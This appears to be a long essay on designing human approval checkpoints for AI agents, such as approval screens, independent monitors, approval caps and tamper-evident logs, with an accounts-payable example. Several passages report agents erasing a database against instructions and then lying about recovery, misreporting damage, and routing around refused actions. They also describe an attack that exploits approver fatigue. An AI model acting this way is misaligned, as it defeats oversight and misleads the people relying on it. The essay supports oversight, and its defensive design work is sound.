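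An approval request with seven rows is too long for a routine payment like the office cleaners' monthly bill. In Salerno's survey, 42% of people said they sometimes skip or cut short their reading of an agent's reasoning because of time, tiredness or too much information. The full version makes sense for actions like changing a bank account, and it should put the effect at the top for people who read only one line.

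### The agent's summary is the weak point

The agent supplies only part of one row in the good request. Its summary would probably repeat any mistake in its proposal, and agents' accounts of the damage they do are also unreliable. In 68% of the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that describe how the agent reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it made false claims about what had happened. An approver therefore can't rely on an agent's summary in the way Australian courts let a minister rely on a department's summary.

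One remedy is to show the employee the source documents so she can compare them with the agent's account, but she has to know what to look for. When Dissanayake and colleagues asked people to supervise a coding agent, the participants ran tests and inspected its output, but those who missed the hidden mistakes never produced the evidence that would have exposed them. The approval request should therefore open the contract at the page with the account number. At least one document should come from a source that neither the agent nor the person requesting the change could have altered.

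A separate system can write the summary instead. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records what the agent's tools do and traces which files came from which, without reading the agent's account of its work. For the auditor example, it produces the statement "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", with links to the steps that support it. In 120 test cases that broke the user's restrictions, the monitor raised an alert in 107, missed seven and reported missing evidence in six. It also raised five false alerts in 120 harmless cases. When the researchers removed part of its records, it detected 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%.

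Hossain and colleagues warn that reviewers may trust such a statement too much, and have not yet tested whether people notice when it is wrong. An independent summary is still better than the agent's own because it is less likely to repeat the agent's mistake, but the approver also needs the links.

The third remedy is a computed preview, in which software works out what an action would change before anything becomes permanent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* introduces a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, which the agent can't do. The researchers tried it on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a clean-up script that also deleted documentation. In eight, the agent saw the list of changes, recognised the damage and undid it. In the other three, it thought the changes were normal, as when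 a script copied a project's source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. The changes in all three tasks were still waiting for the user's decision, but the experiment did not test whether a real user would have rejected them.

Some evidence suggests that people use such lists. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs, which show code changes line by line, less often approved four kinds of risky action without close review, including destructive commands and access to secret files. This may simply be because careful people are more likely both to inspect diffs and to review risky actions closely.

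A preview shows what an action will do but not whether it is a good idea. It can prove that $50,000 will go to the account ending in 9052, but not that the account belongs to Northfield. It also doesn't help with actions that do their harm immediately, such as reading a password and sending it to an attacker. For a payment, the company should compute the effect, show original documents for the facts the payment relies on, and label any explanation the agent wrote as coming from the agent.

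### When explanations make things worse

Showing the approver an explanation of why the action is right may not help them catch mistakes. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation, even an incorrect one. In one set of five experiments with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than working it out from scratch.

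In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. People who saw its verdict, confidence and explanation relied on it too much. Showing only the search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

The third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggests that a screen that looks helpful may not help people catch an agent's errors. Another 12 employees judged an agent's answers, sometimes with an ordinary record of its steps and sometimes with a new interface that ticked off the task's requirements, listed the agent's assumptions and linked each to the relevant evidence. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one. But the study's figures imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The gain came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected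 with the old one.

The new interface helped people find errors faster, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271, but it also made them more confident when they were wrong. Participants who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old. The green ticks may have contributed, because the interface marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's record listed it as met. The results are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants, but they are a reason to keep ticks and "verified" labels off an approval screen unless something other than the agent did the checking.

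Warnings can also make people trust a system more. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had secretly compromised, and few noticed. Alerts that interrupted the work did better than a fixed notice, mainly where checking was easy. But some participants took the warnings as a sign that the system was looking after them, and trusted it more.

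An explanation is useful when it points the approver to something she can check quickly, such as "The new account number does not match page 3 of the contract", ideally with a link to page 3. An explanation like "This change appears consistent with the supplier's request" gives her a reason to stop checking.

### Making the approver think

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts automatic acceptance. One version makes people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. According to *AI Watchdog*, forcing functions have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations in tasks with a single decision. But three of them failed in an experiment where 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Committing first also doesn't stop people from changing their minds for the worse. After seeing AI advice, the pathology experts described earlier abandoned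 a correct judgment more often than they corrected a wrong one.

An approver needs to see a proposal to judge it, but the company can hide the detail she is supposed to check. If an agent proposes changing a supplier's bank account, for example, she could call the supplier and type in the account number she hears, and a program could compare it with the agent's. At five minutes a call and four changes a day, this would take 20 minutes a day. The check fails if she calls a phone number from a fraudster's email, so the phone number should come from the supplier's contract.

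Another method is to ask the approver a question about the case. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some people had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who answered "what if" questions accepted the most. Only the difference between those two groups was statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that asking about assumptions works better than asking nothing. Asking both kinds of question did not improve on asking about assumptions alone.

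In an adjusted analysis, the assumption questions were associated with less accurate feedback than no questions, which weakens the case further. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful but did worse with them, so a company shouldn't choose a method by asking its approvers which they prefer. None of the methods significantly changed how demanding people found the work. At half a minute each, questions on all 60 proposals would take the finance employee 30 minutes a day, and she would soon learn the answers to any that never changed. "Which document shows that this account belongs to Northfield?" is harder to answer by habit than "Have you checked the details?"

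Requiring a written reason doesn't guarantee a careful review, because people can write a sensible reason for a wrong decision. Participants in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had to explain each answer, and across the two interfaces they accepted 22 of 48 wrong ones. Everyone had to write an explanation, so we can't tell whether they would have done worse without it. In the second study, people who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's steps looked reasonable. Writing reasons for 60 proposals a day would also take 20 minutes at 20 seconds each, and an approver in a hurry will paste the same sentence every time. A reason that has to include a fact from the original document would be harder to fake.

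A minimum delay makes approvers wait but doesn't ensure that they check. If the approve button stays locked for 30 seconds, someone who takes six minutes won't notice, while someone who would have clicked through all 60 proposals at once has to wait half an hour. In the experiments by Becker and colleagues on rare targets, people kept missing the targets even when they had to wait before answering. In Hossain's experiment, the group with the log of earlier steps took about five seconds longer per decision than the group with the single statement, and approved more unsafe actions. An approver can also look at something else until the button unlocks. The delay is then harmful, because it removes the four-second approvals that would have shown the company that nobody was reading.

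Adding a second approver takes the most time of any method, because it doubles the reviewing time for the 60 proposals from six hours a day to twelve. Suppose each of two people catches 13.6% of bad actions, as Anthropic's testers did, and either can block a payment. Together they catch about 25% if their mistakes are unrelated, but the second person adds nothing if both overlook the same things, as most students did in the blood-cell experiment. Each may also rely on the other to do the checking. The second person should therefore decide without seeing the first one's answer, and preferably check something different, such as the telephone call instead of the contract. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture on approvals for AI agents, lists two-person approval as a default only for irreversible or destructive actions, such as deleting data.

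None of these methods has strong enough evidence to justify using it on every proposal. For the few account changes each day, having the employee type in a number she got from the supplier looks best, because she can't complete the step without doing the check.

### Tying the approval to the exact action

Even a careful approval offers little protection if the agent can change the action afterwards. *Authorization you build* describes a way to prevent this. It would work as follows for the accounts agent.

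1. Before asking, the software fixes every detail of the change, including the supplier, both account numbers and the documents. From these it calculates a digest, a short code that comes out differently if any detail changes.
2. The employee's approval applies only to that digest. It carries her identity, an expiry time (15 minutes in the lecture's example) and a number that works only once, so nobody can reuse the approval.
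3. Just before carrying out the change, the software recalculates the digest and checks that the facts still hold, for instance that the account on file still ends in 4417. If anything differs, it stops and prepares a new request.
4. Afterwards it writes a receipt with the approval, the results of these checks and the new account number, which it reads back from the accounting system.

The receipt should not depend on what the agent says. In July 2025, according to the lecture, a coding agent on the platform Replit erased a live database with records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The agent then falsely told its user that the data could not be restored.

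A digest protects only the details that go into it. If a developer approves the command `python3 setup.py`, a digest of the command alone won't reveal later changes to the script, so the digest has to cover the script's contents too. Similarly, an approval to "pay the invoices in this folder" needs a fixed list of invoices and amounts, or the agent could pay one that arrived after the employee looked.

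A fifteen-minute expiry is too short for payments that leave the bank in the evening. If approvals keep expiring, the employee will have to approve the same payments again, probably with less attention. A longer expiry is reasonable if the software repeats its checks immediately before the money leaves. Neither the expiry time nor the repeated checks improve the original decision, because they only help ensure that the money goes to the account the employee approved, even if it is the fraudster's and the employee approved it without reading.

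### Making refusal as easy as approval

The approve and deny buttons should be equally prominent and need the same number of clicks. If the company wants reasons, it should ask for them whether the approver approves or denies the request. Utah's warrant system prompts judges for a reason only when they deny an application, which makes approving the easier choice.

The approver also needs an option for when she isn't sure. Participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked them to accept or reject an action. For the finance employee, a "hold" button could stop the payment and send the supplier's details to a colleague who calls the supplier. The time this takes should not count against her targets, and any late fee should come out of the company's general budget, even if the payment turns out to be genuine.

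A refusal also has to stop what the approver meant to stop. One of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests from Codex while fixing a program. Codex eventually stopped asking and carried on another way, and he couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limits he had set. Because users sometimes want the agent to try a different route, Salerno and colleagues suggest letting people choose between refusing a single action and ruling out a whole approach. If the employee refuses to change Northfield's account because she suspects fraud, the software should also block a one-off payment to the account ending in 9052.

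## Limits on how much one person may approve

A better screen and a phone call to the supplier help only if the finance employee has time for them, and the company could still send her more proposals than she can check. Regulators of some other inspection work have dealt with this problem by limiting how much one person may do.

### Slides and suitcases

Cytotechnologists in US laboratories examine slides of cells, such as those from cervical smears, for signs of cancer. Congress tightened the law on laboratories in 1988, after newspapers reported that overworked screeners were missing cancers. The federal rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US regulations, now allows one person to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. *Informatics applied to cytology* gives this rate as 12.5 slides an hour, which is just under five minutes per slide. Someone who screens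 for four hours may examine 50.

Within that maximum, a supervisor must set a personal limit for each screener, based on the accuracy of their work, and reassess it at least every six months. The laboratory has to record each person's slides and hours, including any at other laboratories, so a screener can't examine 100 slides at one laboratory and then examine more at another. Inspectors check these records and can cite a laboratory that hasn't set individual limits.

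The right limit depends on the task. According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, US regulators set a limit of 200 slides a day for the first computer-assisted screening system, which leaves the screener a smaller area of each slide to examine. Draft standards from New York's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2026), are stricter than the federal rule and set a limit of 80 gynaecological slides.

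The cap's effect on accuracy is hard to determine, partly because laboratories measure accuracy badly. Most report catching well over 95% of abnormal smears, but large blinded studies put the figure at around 80%, according to *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), airport staff who screen baggage by X-ray should normally view images for no more than 20 minutes at a stretch, then spend at least ten minutes on something else. EU countries probably enforce this through the quality-control programmes they must run for aviation security.

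The evidence for a 20-minute limit is weak. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) traces the limit to laboratory studies of vigilance, where people watching for simple signals often began to miss them after about 15 minutes. Searching a suitcase is a different task, and in a simulation by Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), screeners did not get worse at it over 60 minutes, with or without breaks, though those without breaks reported more distress.

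The 2023 study took place at a working airport over four months. One group of 22 screeners could work for up to an hour at a time, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. The airport's software adds images of weapons and other threats to X-rays of real bags, so the researchers could count how many each group caught. Both caught about 86%. In the longer sessions, the catch rate held steady unless images came quickly, in which case screeners sped up and missed more as the session went on. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found the same pattern. Among screeners who viewed more than 5.4 images a minute, the catch rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. But the screeners in the 2023 study could stop whenever they felt tired, so the results might be worse at an airport that made everyone work for an hour.

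*Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) used far more data, 642,035 of these test images viewed by 1,482 screeners, and found a small decline even within ordinary sessions. Its figures imply that a screener one standard deviation better than average catches about 92% of the threats, and one equally far below average about 80%. An equally large increase in time on task lowers the catch rate by only about 0.3 percentage points. Choosing and training the right people therefore seems to matter more than the exact length of a session.

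*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that radiologists mostly got better at reading mammograms the longer they worked. One suggested reason is that they can look at each image for as long as they need.

This evidence supports limiting how fast people approve requests more than limiting how long they work in one session. But airport screeners spend about four seconds on an image, and six-minute checks of supplier payments may tire people differently, so a company would have to test this on its own approvers.

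### A model of a tiring approver

*Oversight Has a Capacity*, by the independent researcher Emre Turan, applies the idea of a limit directly to AI agents. It models an approver who catches every dangerous action at first and gets worse after a certain number of reviews, called the capacity. The formula for the approver's reliability *r*, the chance of catching a dangerous action, is:

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

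Here *n* is the number of reviews so far and *C* is the capacity. With a capacity of 25, the approver is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20% after 65 reviews, where it stays.

Turan combined this imaginary approver with a real filter that used fixed rules and a language model to score the risk of 125 actions by a coding agent. Actions above a chosen score went to the approver, and the rest ran automatically. A strict filter overloads the approver, while a lenient one lets dangerous actions run without review. The table shows the best balance for three approver capacities.

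| Approver's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when the approver saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, sending everything to a person was worse than sending about two-thirds. Turan says this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. The filter's scores were measured, but on a small set of deliberately difficult actions that Turan labelled alone.

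The formula also leaves out rest, so it assumes the approver never recovers, and it ignores how long each review takes. Its starting value is probably too high as well. A cap might have prevented the later decline in refusals among Anthropic's testers, but it would not have raised their 17% refusal rate early in a session.

An attacker could exploit an approver's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation with a capacity of 25, this attack succeeded 40% of the time after only 50 harmless actions when a filter sent the approver 88% of the harmless actions. With a filter that sent 26%, the attack didn't succeed until there were about 100 harmless actions, but by 250 it succeeded about 80% of the time.

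Every action in the model either runs automatically or gets an immediate answer from the approver, however tired they are. A real company could also hold the action until someone is fit to review it. A flood of harmless requests would then delay the agent's work instead of getting a malicious action approved.

### How many approvers the accounts agent needs

Suppose the finance employee is perfectly reliable for 40 reviews, or four hours at six minutes each, and then tires according to Turan's formula. If she gets all 600 of the day's proposals, she will catch on average 28% of the bad ones, or fewer than two of the six. If the filter sends her 60, including five bad ones, she will catch on average 93% of those five, although she will still be tired for the last 20 reviews.

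If the company allows each person four hours of careful review a day, it needs two people to review 60 proposals, which takes six hours, and at least fifteen to review all 600, which takes 60 hours. The four-hour limit is only an example, and a company should set its own limit based on how well its approvers perform.

### Why queues need slack

Fifteen approvers with four hours each have exactly enough time for 60 hours of work, but they would fall behind in practice because proposals arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. They can't make up the time they lose when the queue is empty, so the backlog keeps growing.

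The simplest model of a queue shows how quickly delays build up:

average wait = average review time × *u* / (1 − *u*)

The wait is the time before a review begins, and *u* is the share of the approver's available time spent on reviews. The table applies the formula to six-minute reviews, which limit one person to ten proposals an hour.

| Proposals per hour | Share of time busy (*u*) | Average wait |
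|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 7.5 | 75% | 18 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 54 minutes |
| 9.5 | 95% | 114 minutes |

Going from 7.5 to 9.5 proposals an hour adds more than an hour and a half to the average wait. At ten an hour, the formula gives no finite answer.

The model assumes that proposals arrive at random and independently, and that one approver reviews every one in order of arrival. It also assumes that review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The result is a long-run average, which a busy queue may not reach in a single day. If every review took exactly six minutes, the waits would be half as long. If the agent instead submitted all 60 proposals at nine in the morning, the last would wait almost six hours.

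The two approvers could take turns, so that one is always on duty during an eight-hour day. They would then have eight hours for six hours of work, which makes *u* 75% and the average wait 18 minutes. Sixteen people, eight on duty at a time, would be enough for all 600 proposals. A similar model for a shared queue gives an average wait of about ten minutes, even though those on duty are busy 94% of the time. A large team needs proportionally less slack because somebody is usually about to finish.

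A wait of 18 minutes hardly matters for payments that leave the bank in the evening. The greater danger is that approvers hurry when the queue is long, as the airport screeners did when images came quickly. The formula assumes that they still spend six minutes on each review. If approvers have far more work than they can review properly and the queue is still short, they have probably stopped checking.

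### Rules for a limit

The accounts agent's limit could look like this.

| Rule | Setting |
|---|---|
| Hourly cap | 10 proposals per person |
| Daily cap | 40 proposals per person, across all the systems they approve for |
| Harder cases | A bank-account change that needs a phone call counts as two |
| Rotation | The two approvers swap every hour |
| Overflow | Unanswered proposals wait, and expire as refused after two working days |
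| Throttle | The agent submits nothing new for approval while ten proposals are waiting |

The hourly cap prevents someone from clearing the day's 40 proposals in ten minutes, just as the laboratory rule requires at least eight hours for 100 slides. The daily cap has to cover all of a person's reviews, because an employee who approves for three agents could otherwise do 40 for each. Counting harder cases as two also has a precedent in laboratories, where some slides with cells on half the area or less count as half a slide.

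The best timing for breaks is uncertain. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a review of research on controllers' schedules, reports apparently contradictory evidence on how long people can work without a break. It therefore seems sensible to set a maximum time between breaks and let approvers stop earlier when they are tired. Mitchell and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, rotating people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. The employee could spend her hours away from the queue processing invoices by hand, which would also keep her in practice.

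The overflow rule matters most when something goes wrong. If one of the two approvers is ill, the other can review only 40 of the day's 60 proposals, and the remaining 20 have to wait. The next day brings another 60, so the two of them face 80, which uses up their combined cap. The company therefore needs a third person who can step in. Until the backlog clears, approvers should take proposals in order of deadline and possible loss instead of order of arrival.

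An unanswered proposal must never count as approved. The company also shouldn't shorten the queue by loosening the filter on busy days, because the extra actions would then run without review. Delaying an action can also do harm, for example when a security agent proposes disconnecting a hacked computer. The company should decide in advance which urgent actions may run without approval, and record them as automatic.

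The throttle keeps the backlog from growing without limit. The software around the agent has to enforce it, because the agent might split one request into several or look for another way to finish its task. While the queue is full, the agent can still read invoices and do other work that needs no approval. A separate limit on each sender would stop a fraudster from filling the queue with hundreds of fake invoices and delaying everyone else's payments.

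### The cost of a cap and the risk of a quota

Companies use agents to work faster and save money, and a cap on approvals makes the agents wait for people. How much this matters depends on how many proposals people must review. Suppose that, before the company had an agent, staff spent ten minutes on each of the 600 daily payments and record changes, or 100 hours a day. At six minutes per review, checking every proposal would take 60 hours, but checking only 60 proposals would take six, so the company would keep most of the savings.

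The objection is stronger for agents whose work stops at each approval. A coding agent that needs ten approvals in a row and waits 18 minutes for each spends three hours waiting. Its developers would do better to approve a plan or confine the agent to an environment where mistakes are easy to undo than to ask an approver to answer faster.

Caps can also be too strict or out of date. Buser and colleagues think airports should consider sessions of 30 or 40 minutes, since the 20-minute limit makes staffing harder and screeners considered about half an hour ideal. In a comment to US laboratory advisers, Roberson (2012) asked for more flexibility because the 100-slide cap dates from before automated screening. A company should be willing to raise its cap if approvers still catch bad proposals at the higher number. A long queue alone is a reason to hire another approver or slow the agent down rather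 than raise the cap.

If the company can't afford enough approvers, it can give the agent less to do, or let more actions run without approval and openly accept the risk. Either is better than keeping the approval step but giving people 48 seconds for a check that takes six minutes.

A cap can turn into a quota when managers treat the maximum as the expected amount. An employee who has to finish 40 proposals a day will rush the difficult ones. The US slide rule says that the maximum "must not be employed as an individual's performance target". Mitchell and colleagues also recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

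Slack in the queue also gives approvers time for difficult cases. When two approvers share 60 proposals on a normal day, each reviews about 30, well below the cap of 40. If a manager starts asking why they aren't reviewing 40, the company is about to lose both the slack and that extra time.

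## Records that show whether judgment was exercised

An approver who reviews 30 proposals a day, well under her cap of 40, could still be clicking through them unread. The company can't find out from an ordinary log, where her decision on a supplier's new bank account might look like this:

> 2026-11-17 11:36:04 `update_supplier` id=1874 APPROVED user=m.osei

The line proves only that somebody using her account clicked a button at 11:36. If the money turns out to have gone to a fraudster, nobody will be able to tell whether she called the supplier or whether her screen showed the old account number.

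### What a useful record holds

A fuller record of the same decision could look like this (the details are invented). The last column shows which conditions of a real approval each entry helps to judge.

| Field | Entry | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Replace Calder Signs' account ending in 2206 with one ending in 7715, then pay an $18,400 invoice on Friday | Would refuse a bad proposal |
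| Screen shown | Saved copy, with both account numbers and links to the documents | Has independent facts |
| Evidence opened | Supplier's email, 40 seconds; invoice, 30 seconds; contract, 1 minute 10 seconds; call to the number in the contract, 4 minutes 50 seconds | Has independent facts; has time and skill |
| Decision | Approved the account change after ten minutes; could also have held or refused it | Can stop the action |
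| Reason | "Spoke to Ana in accounts on the contract number. They changed banks on 2 November and she read me the new number." | Reaches an own view |
| Changes asked for | "Don't pay the $18,400 yet. The invoice still has the old account, so get a corrected one." | Reaches an own view; can stop the action |
| Workload | Fourth review since 11:00, eleventh today; two proposals waiting | Has time and skill |
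| What the action did | Accounting system shows 7715; payment held on Friday, then sent to 7715 on 24 November after a corrected invoice arrived | Can stop the action |

The employee typed only the reason and the change she wanted. The software collected everything else.

Her request to hold the payment is the best evidence in the record that she exercised judgment. She could hardly have made the request without looking at the invoice, and the payment was held, so she had real control over it. The record can't show that she would have refused a bad proposal, because this one was good. But it preserves the proposal, so someone else can judge whether it deserved approval.

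The software has to save the screen at the moment of the decision instead of rebuilding it later. Once the change goes through, the accounting system lists 7715 as Calder Signs' account, and a rebuilt screen might show that number where she saw 2206.

The last field should come from the accounting system and the bank, not from the agent. UT Austin's lecture on approvals recommends recording both the predicted and the observed effects of an action. If the employee approved a change to one supplier and the agent altered two, the comparison would show that the error happened after her decision.

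### Reasons written afterwards

The employee's reason is more credible because she wrote it before anyone disputed the decision. In *Phosphate Resources Ltd v Minister for the Environment, Heritage and the Arts* (2008), an Australian judge gave no weight to reasons that a minister had signed about six weeks after his decision. A company that mined phosphate on Christmas Island, an Australian territory, wanted to mine new areas there. The environment minister, Malcolm Turnbull, refused on 27 April 2007. The law required him to consider the company's environmental impact statement, which made the main case for the mine, but his department had marked it "N/A" on its list of things he had to consider.

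The company asked the minister for his reasons. Officials spent about four weeks drafting them, and government lawyers reviewed the draft. The minister received it in a briefing dated 13 June and signed it the next day without changes. The statement of reasons ran to 134 paragraphs, many of which began "I found that" and settled technical questions about the island's ferns, owls and bats. It also listed the impact statement among the evidence for his findings.

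Justice Buchanan did not accept that these had been the minister's reasons in April. There was no evidence that anyone had put such findings to him before he decided, and he received the draft without the underlying reports. The briefing invited him to change anything that didn't reflect his reasoning, but that invitation came from a template. The minister had also refused the mine under five sets of legal protections, while the later document gave reasons for only three.

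The judge relied instead on the briefings from before the decision. He concluded that the minister had not taken the impact statement into account, and set the refusal aside. He did not accuse the minister of bad faith, because a minister can honestly sign what trusted officials have written. The minister could have adopted a similar analysis if he had seen it in April.

Without those earlier briefings, the 134 paragraphs would have been hard to challenge. The company accepted the paragraphs as accurate until late in the hearing, which may be why the Federal Court of Australia (2008) awarded it only half of its remaining costs. A saved approval screen can serve the same purpose as the briefings, or as the emails that outweighed later testimony in the humanities-grants case.

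American courts have a similar rule for government agencies. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court held that a court may uphold an agency's order only on the grounds the agency gave when it made the order. The agency then reached the same result for different reasons, and the Court upheld the new order in 1947. In 2020 the Court applied the rule to the government's decision to end DACA, a programme that protects from deportation some people who came to the United States as children. The Court refused to consider further reasons that a new secretary had supplied nine months after the decision. An agency can explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision, but it can't add new reasons to the old decision.

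Neither rule binds a company's finance department, but the same problem arises there. After a loss, the employee knows which detail mattered and has a strong incentive to remember checking it. A language model could also write in seconds the kind of document that took the minister's officials four weeks. The software should therefore leave the reason box empty for her to fill in, lock her answer when she decides, and separately date anything she adds later.

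### What auditors ask about a signature

Financial auditors also deal with signatures like these. A 2002 US law requires larger public companies to have an outside auditor assess their internal controls, the checks meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. In many of these controls, a manager reviews something and signs it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for the audits and inspects the auditors' work.

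In 2004 the SEC, the US markets regulator, published the board's first standard on the subject. It discusses an employee who signs a voucher package, the papers that support a payment. Her signature doesn't necessarily mean that she reviewed the papers carefully, or at all. If the signature isn't persuasive enough as evidence, the auditor should repeat her check, for example by going over the prices and sums. The auditor might also ask her what she looks for and how many errors she has found, and ask her supervisors whether they know of any she missed.

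Another example in the standard is a sales manager who investigates invoices with unusually high or low profit margins. Asking him whether he does this is not enough. The auditor has to look for other evidence, such as the reports he used, and find out what he did about the discrepancies.

The PCAOB's current standard, *AS 2201*, ranks the kinds of evidence that a control works. Asking people is the weakest and is never enough on its own to conclude that a control is effective. Watching them work is stronger, followed by inspecting documents and then repeating the check, which is strongest. This is another reason to save what the approver saw, because nobody can properly repeat her check without it.

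Auditors don't always follow these rules. In its 2025 inspection of KPMG, the PCAOB (2026) identified eight audits in which the firm had too little evidence for its opinion. In three of them, KPMG had tested a review without evaluating what the reviewers did. One of these clients required someone to test and approve changes to a computer system before they went live, much as a company might require for changes to an agent's rules. KPMG didn't evaluate how that person checked the changes. This also weakened its test of an automated control over purchases, which used data from the same system. The inspectors faulted only KPMG's evidence, so the clients' reviews may have been good.

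The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) lists the same failing among those its inspectors often see. It also describes auditors who didn't consider that a reviewer had incomplete information. The equivalent at a checkpoint would be ignoring information missing from the screen.

Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* reports that the share of the four largest firms' inspected audits that had too little evidence fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) asks whether the firms have improved or political pressure has weakened the regulator, and concludes that any answer must be speculative. A company should be just as cautious about explaining why its own reviewers have stopped finding problems in approval records.

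*Perspectives on Management Review Controls* (Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt, 2020) draws on 32 interviews at eight public companies and with their auditors. It recommends documenting the information a reviewer uses, the steps she takes, the criteria she applies, and what the review doesn't cover. For example, the finance department could make it a criterion that any invoice more than 10% above the order is questioned. The employee could then write "4% above the order" instead of "amount OK", and a colleague could check the figure. For an invoice over the threshold, the record should show whom she asked and what they answered.

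Company staff in these interviews complained that detailed records lead auditors to ask more questions, which require more records. The complaint is plausible, although the study was supported by an auditors' group and a finance executives' group, which both have an interest in less paperwork. The company can limit the burden by writing down its criteria once and letting the software collect most of the rest. Fogarty and colleagues also heard that managers document a review more willingly when they use it to run the business. The finance employee might feel the same about her notes if she could use them to look up whom to call the next time Calder Signs changes banks.

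### Keeping the record safe

After a loss, the approver, the finance director who set her workload and the team that runs the agent may all want to change the record. Neither they nor the agent should be able to. The software should write each entry to a store that accepts additions but no changes or deletions. Someone outside the finance department, such as the head of internal audit, should control that store.

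Digests, the short codes that tie an approval to one exact action, can also reveal tampering. Each log entry contains the digest of the one before it. If someone alters an old entry, its digest no longer matches the copy in the next entry. A person with full control of the log could recalculate the whole chain, so the company should also send the latest digest every day to an outsider, such as its auditor. The chain can't reveal payments that bypassed the checkpoint and never entered the log, so the company has to find those by matching its bank statements against the log.

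Closing the record quickly leaves less time to change it. Partly for this reason, the PCAOB has cut the deadline for auditors to complete their files from 45 days after issuing a report to 14. An approval record can close as soon as the approver decides, with the result added later as a separate entry. Emergency approvals that skip the normal steps need more documentation, and UT Austin's lecture recommends stronger identity checks, fuller logging and a review afterwards.

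How long to keep the records depends on how late an error can be discovered. US auditors must keep their working papers for seven years. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but a supplier or auditor may not notice a wrong payment until after the end of the year. The company could keep the proposal, screen, evidence, decision and reason for as long as its other payment records, and delete the detailed viewing times after about a year unless someone has disputed the payment. If it stores those times in a separate file and puts only the file's digest in the main record, deleting the file won't break the chain.

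### Gaming, surveillance and blame

Approvers who have to give a reason for every decision will start pasting in stock phrases like "checked against invoice". The minister's repeated "I found that" was a more elaborate version of the same thing. For a routine payment, such as the office cleaners' monthly bill, the company should let the approver leave the reason blank, which is at least honest. For a change of bank account, it can require the name of the person who confirmed the new number.

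Viewing times are also easy to fake, because an approver who knows that the software is timing her can leave the contract open without reading it. The company should use these times mainly to spot approvals that were too quick for the approver to have read anything, and should never reward long ones. Noticing an error, such as an invoice that still has the old account number, is harder to fake.

A manager could use the same data to see how long the employee spends on every document and how she compares with her colleagues. If the employee expects this, she may try to make her record look good, for instance by refusing sound payments to seem careful. Where the GDPR applies, the company may collect only the personal data it needs for its purpose and must not keep it longer than necessary.

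Recording what happens inside the approval screen and the time and length of calls to suppliers should be enough, without keystrokes, webcam images or call audio. The company should tell approvers what it records, show managers only team totals, and let someone outside the department open one person's data for a stated reason, such as a loss. Some careless approvers will go unnoticed for longer under these rules, but a large number of four-second approvals would still show up in the team totals and justify a closer look.

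Madeleine Clare Elish describes another danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which the operators took much of the blame. A light in the control room went out when the system commanded a valve to close, so the operators believed the valve had closed, but it was stuck open.

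A detailed approval record could make such blame easier to assign. It might show that the employee had the contract open for 70 seconds and still missed a wrong account number, but not that her manager had just halved the number of approvers. The record should also cover the conditions she worked under, including the queue, the caps in force, who set them, and any warnings she gave about them. Such evidence protected the certifying officer at the National Science Foundation, whom GAO excused because he had thousands of payments a month to certify.

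The record of a decision protects the approver only if she can access it. After a loss, the company could disclose that she spent 70 seconds on the review and leave out how long her queue was. She should have a right to the complete records of her own decisions, even after she leaves the company.

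## Auditing the approvers and the checkpoint
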